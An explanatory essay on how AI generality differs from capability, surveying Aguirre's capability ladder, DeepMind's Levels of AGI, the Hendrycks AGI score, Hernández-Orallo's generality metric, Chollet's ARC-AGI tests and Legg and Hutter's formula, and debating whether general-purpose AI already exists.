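# Should superhuman general-purpose AI be built? Generality, capability and the case for limits

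## What do "general-purpose", "superhuman" and "AGI" mean?

General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers never specifically trained it to do. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The same model can draft letters, translate, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Superhuman general-purpose AI would perform at least as well as top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, which involve thinking and handling information rather than physical work. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build something of this kind. Researchers, governments and the public disagree about whether they should, and the disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing an AI system's generality from its capability.

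Generality is the range of tasks a system can do competently. Capability is how well it performs the tasks it attempts, often compared with humans. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

| | Limited capability | Superhuman capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A spam filter | A chess engine |
| **General** | A small language model | Superhuman general-purpose AI |

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. A chess engine that beats the world champion and a spam filter that sorts email tolerably are both narrow, because neither can do anything else. Even a pocket calculator strictly counts as superhuman and narrow, like the chess engine, because no human can match it at arithmetic. A small language model is more general. It will attempt a sonnet, a recipe and a tax question, but do most of them badly. The AI policy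 researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, put the original ChatGPT of November 2022 in roughly this position, below human level in most ways but general in a sense that did not apply to AI before large language models. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind drew up a more detailed grid that classifies AI by generality and capability.

The line between narrow and general AI is less firm than the table suggests, because it depends on what counts as one task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a common example of narrow AI. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, lists AlphaFold 3, the system's successor, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

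"General" also has more than one sense. It can refer to breadth (how many domains a system covers), evenness (whether it avoids failing at easy tasks) or adaptability (whether it can learn new tasks). A system may be broad but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Its glossary defines "capabilities" as both the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, so the term includes part of what "general" means.

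### How predicting text makes a model general

Almost all prominent modern AI runs on neural networks, mathematical structures made up of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's score on some task. For most of the field's history, developers trained each network for one particular purpose. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), observed that this was true of every landmark system he listed, from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

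A language model is also trained on a single score, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text. Developers give the network a passage, have it assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and adjust the weights so that the true continuation gets a higher probability. They repeat this across an enormous collection of writing of all kinds. Predicting that text well takes some of the knowledge that went into writing it. Continuing "the capital of Mongolia is" takes a little geography, finishing a sum takes arithmetic, and completing a half-written program takes some way of tracking what the program does. The score therefore rewards thousands of skills without developers having to name them.

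If a language model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, its penalty for that word is −log *p*, and its loss is the average penalty over the text. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is one bit for a word given a probability of 1 in 2, and ten bits for a word given a probability of 1 in 1,024. An ideal compression program that used the model's predictions would need about as many bits to store the text as the model's total penalty, which is why researchers treat prediction and compression as equivalent. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to reduce this loss.

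Pre-training, which is training on raw text, produces a base model. In post-training, developers train that model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or answers that a program can check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from size alone.

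All this makes the scope of a language model harder to predict than that of a chess program. Engineers who build a chess program cannot predict which move it will choose in a difficult position, since they would then play as well as it does, but they know it will only play chess. For a language model, pre-training loss helps researchers forecast overall strength, as Kaplan notes, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. Some abilities arise unexpectedly, and developers have to find them by testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these abilities hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup".

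### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication on numbers that may have a fractional part. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow: a machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. The total suits measuring the training of a model, and the rate suits measuring its use. Some proposals to restrict AI by law limit both.

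The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A cluster of chips sustaining 10^19 FLOP/s would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to do that much computation.

More compute has generally meant a more capable model, but compute is an input and does not measure capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post that quotes Anthropic's statement, adds that the figure includes post-training. Better methods had produced more capable models with the same amount of compute.

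### Aguirre's ladder

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) names the levels of capability that a general system might reach. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He argues against building the upper levels, but one can use his names without accepting that argument.

| Level | Aguirre's definition, condensed | Aguirre's examples, early 2025 |
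|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive general-purpose AI | Average human level, sometimes above it | OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive general-purpose AI | Human expert level on most tasks, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
| Superhuman general-purpose AI | Expert level or beyond on roughly all intellectual tasks, autonomously, with efficient learning | None |
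| Superintelligence | Far beyond humans in all domains, including their collective expertise | None |

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the right-hand column. Aguirre points out that no human meets the third level, since nobody is a top expert in everything, though a large group of top experts would meet it if they could somehow be combined. The fourth level compares AI with institutions. A superintelligence would be better at theoretical physics than the whole community of theoretical physicists. It might get there by thinking better, or through speed and numbers. As a minimum, Aguirre imagines many closely coordinated systems, each more capable than the best human expert and running at 100 times human speed. The levels are points on a continuum, and Aguirre doubts that any sharp line separates the third from the fourth.

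The third level is usually called AGI, short for artificial general intelligence. In the 2024 version of the essay, Aguirre used "superhuman general-purpose AI" instead, for two reasons. The longer name distinguishes generality from capability, since a system can be fully general-purpose without being superhuman. It also avoids implying that AGI is a separate invention that has yet to be made. If general-purpose systems already exist, stronger ones may arrive gradually, without a single breakthrough.

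That second reason is a factual claim as well as a choice of words. In the 2025 essay, Aguirre backed it with a list of abilities in which AI then fell short of human experts, and guessed how each would reach human level. For long-range planning, he gave a 10% chance that enlarging existing systems would be enough, 85% that it would take a combination with other known techniques, and 5% that it would need new ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also oppose building such systems, were less sure. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that a little more scale might be enough, but also that today's methods might lack some important component of general intelligence, and that supplying it might take one new algorithm or four. If a component is missing, "general-purpose" overstates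 how general current systems are, and a breakthrough is still to come.

### Autonomy as a third property

By March 2025 Aguirre had returned to the old abbreviation but redefined it as A-G-I, for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or review. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, close to what "capability" means above. Aguirre reserves A-G-I for the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which at the time of writing only humans had.

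Systems with only one or two of the three properties are common. A Go program plays superbly and chooses its own moves, but it can only play Go. A chatbot that waits for a question and leaves a person to check the answer is general but has little autonomy. Aguirre calls the alternative to A-G-I "Tool AI", which means systems designed to stay under human control, either because they lack at least one of the three properties or because they carry guarantees about their behavior.

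A system could in principle be superhuman without being autonomous, for example if it only answered questions. In practice the two are linked, because a more capable system tends to be more reliable, and a more reliable system is easier to leave unsupervised. Aguirre calculates that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step task only about half the time if every step had to go right (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). The ladder also mixes autonomy with capability by including autonomy in the definitions of its second and third levels. A system could therefore match experts at everything and still miss the third level because it needed supervision.

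### Which human, at which task?

All of these terms rely on a loose comparison with people. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre names two difficulties with "human-level" intelligence. First, people differ enormously in their ability at any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, which may be correlated in humans but not in machines, and an AI will be far above people in some and well below them in others. The first difficulty appears in the chapter itself, where the text sets the human-competitive level at that of a "typical professional" but the table sets it at that of an average human. These standards are very different for tasks like drafting a contract or reading an X-ray.

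It can be impossible to say exactly when AI matched humans, even in one narrow skill. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that no particular day marked the arrival of human-level chess programs, although that point had clearly passed by the time a machine could easily beat the world champion. Their book, If Anyone Builds It, applies "superhuman" to AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, and allows that top humans may keep an edge in a few tasks. This definition is looser than Aguirre's, which requires top expert performance on essentially everything.

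"AGI" is even looser, because people who use the term disagree about which property to measure as well as what level of it is needed. Toner collected several definitions. One from OpenAI describes "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it requires autonomy and counts only paid tasks. Google DeepMind's requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks and leaves out autonomy. The researcher François Chollet defines AGI by how efficiently it learns skills outside its training data, which is a measure of adaptability and sets no particular level of performance. Aguirre adds a reported clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that defined AGI as AI that earned OpenAI $100 billion.

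The term "AGI" worked better when it was new. Toner dates it to the early 2000s, when people used it to distinguish the idea from narrow systems, such as programs that read zip codes or detected credit card fraud. AI at the time fell short of every definition, so the differences among them hardly mattered. Now the best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may still agree on every fact about those systems.

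The longer names let us ask about generality and capability separately. If Aguirre is right that general-purpose AI is already here, the remaining question is whether anyone should deliberately make it superhuman.

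## How can generality be measured apart from capability?

Measuring generality by counting the tasks a system does competently requires deciding what counts as competent, which is a question about capability. Researchers have several ways to avoid this problem, but their measures disagree, partly because they test different kinds of generality. A system can do many tasks but do some much better than others, or it can be good at learning new puzzles and useless at everything else.

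### Breadth

The simplest measure of breadth is a count. Write a long list of tasks, choose a pass mark, and work out the share of tasks that the system passes:

breadth at pass mark *p* = (tasks on which the system reaches *p*) ÷ (all tasks on the list)

A system's measured breadth depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose a system beats 95% of skilled people at 30 tasks out of 100, beats 60% of them at another 60, and fails at the last 10. Its breadth is 90% if the pass mark is the median skilled person, but 30% if the pass mark is the top tenth.

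The Google DeepMind grid mentioned earlier uses this idea. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. From Level 2 up, the paper compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

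| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
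| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet |

To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The range includes "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, by the paper's estimate, the leading chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated Emerging overall. The paper's 2025 update kept that rating, as Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*

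The grid sorts systems clearly but is not yet a measure, because Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark. They leave open which tasks to include, whether any are compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Nobody could write a complete list of tasks, so they suggest a "living" benchmark that testers keep adding to. In practice, a system would count as general once its remaining failures were too obscure to matter.

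Percentiles can also hide lapses. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, even though it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. A list of human skills would also leave out anything that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might, for example, learn to communicate with animals, which would increase its generality as well as its capability.

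### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) provide the missing list of abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, which is well short of superhuman. They chose the abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most of the major tests psychologists give to individuals. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

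One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system's total is its "AGI score".

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
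| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the test items are easy for people. One is to say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and another is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories and on avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as if from memory.

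Each domain is worth at most 10 points, so a model that proves new theorems gets no more for mathematics than GPT-5 did. This cap makes the total a better guide to breadth than an uncapped average, which one very high score could raise. But the total still mixes breadth with capability, because a model with half marks in all ten domains would tie with one with full marks in five and zero in the rest.

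The total can also hide a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The weakness is hidden because the scores are added up, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes is equivalent to taking an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each has at least one score of zero. That seems too harsh, but no way of combining the scores is neutral.

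The score also depends on the list of domains. The 16-ability version of the theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging them in Hendrycks and colleagues' list, and averaging over nine domains, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensory and motor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues mostly leave out, so a system with perfect marks in all the cognitive domains and none for sensing and moving would score 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

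It is also unclear how well a theory of human abilities fits machines. Morris and colleagues had warned that many psychological tests may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a small sample of tests is informative about a person's abilities. The same sample may be less informative about an AI system whose abilities are not correlated in the same way.

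GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, and nobody seems to have published a full score for a later one. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if it ran inside software that let it act as an agent, but gave no figure. Anyone scoring such a system would have to decide whether to count what the software adds. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long inputs as "capability contortions", ways of using one strength to cover for a missing one. They think it matters whether a system remembers last week's meeting or looks it up in its notes, even if a user may not care, because rereading notes takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

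### Evenness

A system that proves theorems but miscounts the letters in a word has uneven abilities. Comparing its scores in different subjects is an imperfect way to measure this unevenness, because the result depends on how the tester grouped the questions and whether the subjects are equally hard. A student can get full marks in arithmetic and none in quantum field theory without having unusually uneven abilities, because quantum field theory is much harder.

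Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, take difficulty into account from the start. On their view, a fully general system solves everything up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. They plot the system's success rate, ψ(*h*), against task difficulty, *h*, and calculate four quantities from the curve:

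- capability = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*, the area under the curve
- *M* = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*, which counts each success in proportion to its difficulty
- spread = √(2*M* − capability²)
- generality = 1 ÷ spread

A simple example shows why the formula works. A system that solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing harder has capability *c* and an *M* of *c*²/2, so 2*M* equals capability squared and the spread is zero. If some of its successes move from easy tasks to hard ones, its capability stays the same, but *M* and the spread both increase.

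Suppose System A solves every task up to difficulty 4 and half of those from 4 to 6. Its capability is 4 + 1 = 5 and its *M* is 8 + 5 = 13, so its spread is √(26 − 25) = 1. System B solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 10. Its capability is also 5, but its *M* is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The table adds two extreme cases with the same capability.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
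|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| A | Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Savant | Nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All four systems would average 50% on tasks spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. Yet a user can rely on A for any task below difficulty 4, whereas B may fail at any task. This measure of generality separates it from capability more cleanly than the others discussed here. For example, a weak system that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and none above it would have a capability of only 1 but infinite generality.

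Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic progressions, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series based on arithmetic progressions but failed easy series based on other patterns. People can be uneven too. Of 496 people who tried a set of mazes, about 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

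Measured generality depends on the scale of difficulty. A tester can base the scale on the task itself, for instance on the number of items to remember, or on how often others fail. In a test on classifying iris flowers, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied two reasonable difficulty scales to the same 419 programs, and the most general program was different on each. The choice of scale matters even more when comparing people with AI. An AI system that fails at counting letters looks erratic if the scale is based on what humans find easy, but humans might look erratic on a scale based on the failures of AI systems.

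Generality also depends on the units of difficulty, so doubling every difficulty value halves it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use a normalized version to compare results between tests. It runs from −1 to 1, and a system like B, whose success does not depend on difficulty, scores 0.

Evenness also differs from breadth, since a program could be perfectly even on letter series and unable to do anything else. To cover all tasks at once, a tester would need a single difficulty scale on which, say, a maze and a translation could be equally hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think such a scale may be possible, but researchers have not agreed on one.

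### Adaptability

Neither a count of abilities nor a difficulty curve shows how a system came by its skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point about the ten-domain score, which covers many domains but does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions. François Chollet had made a similar argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training examples, so skill by itself says little about intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

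intelligence = average over tasks of [ *w* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*) ]

- The average runs over a chosen scope of tasks, such as those that humans can learn.
- *θ* is the level of skill that the system has to reach on a task, and *w* is the value placed on reaching it there.
- *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula.
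- *GD* is generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the training already gives away the whole solution, and it rises as the system has to work out more for itself.
- *P* stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system had before training.
- *E* stands for experience, the relevant information that the system took in during training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with *w* and *θ* both set to 1, a single curriculum and a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The second has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. By this definition, the first is four times as intelligent because it reached the same skill with lower priors and less experience.

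Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet defines *GD*, *P* and *E* through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method exists for finding those. In practice, researchers use the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of the 2019 paper. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

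ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. For each level, it compares AI systems with the median number of actions taken by the people who finished. A system that completes a level only after much trial and error therefore does worse than one that learns quickly.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, AI has matched people at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

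The result also depended on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% when that software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and at best 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The gap remained in the results of December 4, 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led under these stricter conditions, with 81.2%. ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under the stricter conditions.

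Counting actions captures only part of Chollet's formula, because it measures the experience a system needs inside the game but little of the knowledge it had beforehand. ARC Prize tries to limit the benefit of such knowledge by using only very basic concepts in the games. But a model that has trained on a large share of the world's writing, and perhaps on many similar puzzles, still starts with an advantage over an ordinary person. The count also excludes computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

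Doing well on ARC-AGI also takes less breadth than the name suggests. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later the winner scored 91.25%. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A program that does little besides solve such puzzles can apparently make some progress on a test of adaptability.

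### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had taken a more abstract approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as a single sum:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far, and Υ is its intelligence. An environment, *μ*, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game or a stock market. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer program could simulate. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates *μ*, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment that takes 10 bits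 to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

The formula measures adaptability because the agent has to act to find out which environment it is in, and it misses rewards if it learns slowly. The formula also measures breadth because the sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate.

But it does not separate generality from capability. Suppose one agent gets full reward in a single 3-bit environment and nothing anywhere else, while another gets full reward only in eight 6-bit environments. Both score 1/8, although the second succeeds in eight times as many environments. The formula is also impossible to compute, for the same reason as Chollet's, and its weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. With an odd enough choice of language, an agent that most people would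 call stupid could outscore a smarter one.

### Can anything be fully general?

Some critics think the search for a measure of generality is misguided, because no system can be general. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known of these in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem is equally likely, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average.

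Suppose someone sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences, and each three-digit opening is followed by 0 in one of them and 1 in another. If all 16 are equally likely, the guesser will be right half the time on average, whether they always expect the pattern to continue, always expect it to break, or toss a coin. A method can beat chance on some sequences only by doing worse than chance on others. By this argument, every successful system is a specialist, including humans, and some researchers would prefer the field to aim for specialized systems that adapt quickly.

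The theorem is correct, but it assumes that all problems are equally likely, and in our world they are not. Most of the problems it averages over are patternless noise that nobody will need to solve. Real problems come from a world with stable physical laws, where objects persist and the past is some guide to the future. A method that exploits those regularities can do better than chance on a huge range of real tasks, and it does not matter that it would do worse in a universe without them. Chollet made this argument in 2019. Legg and Hutter's formula reflects a version of the same idea, because it gives simple, regular environments most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise suggest giving more weight to problems that take fewer resources to solve.

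I don't see how a critic could conclude from the theorem that a system as broad as a human, or much broader, is impossible.

 The theorem rules out only a system that beats chance across every conceivable problem, and no one is trying to build that.

The reply does make generality relative to a set of tasks. Chollet's example is the traveling salesman problem. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but bad at finding the longest one, a problem that is just as well-defined but has little practical use. Human intelligence is general across roughly the tasks that human life presents. Whether an AI system counts as general therefore depends on whose tasks are on the list, and the answer would be different for a list of office tasks than for one that included cooking in a stranger's kitchen.

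## Do general-purpose AI systems already exist?

If "general-purpose" means able to handle a wide range of tasks at some level of skill, such systems have existed for several years, and few people in the field deny it. Researchers disagree about whether stronger descriptions, such as "AGI" or "human-level intelligence", also apply. Some think they do, while others think current systems still lack abilities that almost every working adult has. A third group, which includes the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, rejects the question because they think nothing is truly general, not even human intelligence.

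### Those who say yes

Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose AI was already here, at roughly the level of a typical person. He compared using it to having a "smart but limited temp worker". His evidence was mostly exam results. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, while human experts averaged 70%. On a test of 57 academic subjects, the best models got about 90%. No one could score that high in all 57, though an expert might in one. He does not think superhuman general-purpose AI exists yet, so he thinks there is still time to prevent it.

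In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, despite their many flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later machines soon far surpassed it.

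*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), also answers yes. The four researchers work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science at UC San Diego. In an article for the university, Erika Johnson explains that they look for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or superintelligence. They think it unfair to demand perfection or complete mastery of a machine when no individual person has either.

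Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the humans as human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people make. They think the leading models have passed the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

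People who argue that general-purpose AI already exists answer most objections by comparing models with humans. They say that hallucinating doesn't disqualify a model, because people also have false memories and biases. Nor, they argue, does lacking a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

This comparison with people is also the weakest part of the argument, because an AI system's abilities may not be correlated the way ours are. A student who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad can surely also remember this morning's conversation, but we can't assume that of a model. Its expert-tier results are good evidence of expertise in the fields tested, but weaker evidence of other abilities.

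Some critics object to judging intelligence by behavior at all, because our concept of intelligence comes from human minds, whereas engineers built language models to predict text. That difference may matter for whether a model understands anything, but it matters less for generality, which is the range of tasks a system can do.

### Those who say not yet

People who answer "not yet" usually accept the exam results, but they think a general-purpose system must also keep learning after its training ends, remember what it learned, and be trustworthy with a long piece of work.

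The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release and reported that the model solved some software tasks that no public model it had previously evaluated had solved. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model chose poorly which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

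OpenAI described a similar limit in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

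According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues reply that industry leaders often set the standard by what would be profitable, and ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, none of which we expect of individual people.

That point is fair, but it does not settle the question of memory. Almost anyone can learn a new colleague's name and remember it a month later. But a person with severe amnesia can be clearly intelligent and still be unable to do most jobs. Lasting memory therefore seems essential for an AI to replace an employee, but much less important for it to count as intelligent.

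### Is anyone general?

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors proposed dropping the idea of AGI altogether. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what "AGI" means.
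4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI) instead. They think this goal favors self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without human labels, and world models, which let a system predict the results of its actions.

To support the first position, they cite Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Carlsen is superb compared with other people but poor compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. In their view, we call Carlsen good at chess only because humans are generally bad at it. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and we rarely think of the countless tasks we cannot do.

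Their fourth position rests on three tests. A definition of AGI should describe something possible, use "general" consistently, and allow researchers to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as impossible to achieve with finite resources. They reject the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, because it uses a human standard and humans are not general. The same objection applies to the definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which calls for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

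Hassabis had already replied to the claim that people are not general, and Elon Musk took the same side. They said the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory), they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

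Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain resembles a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

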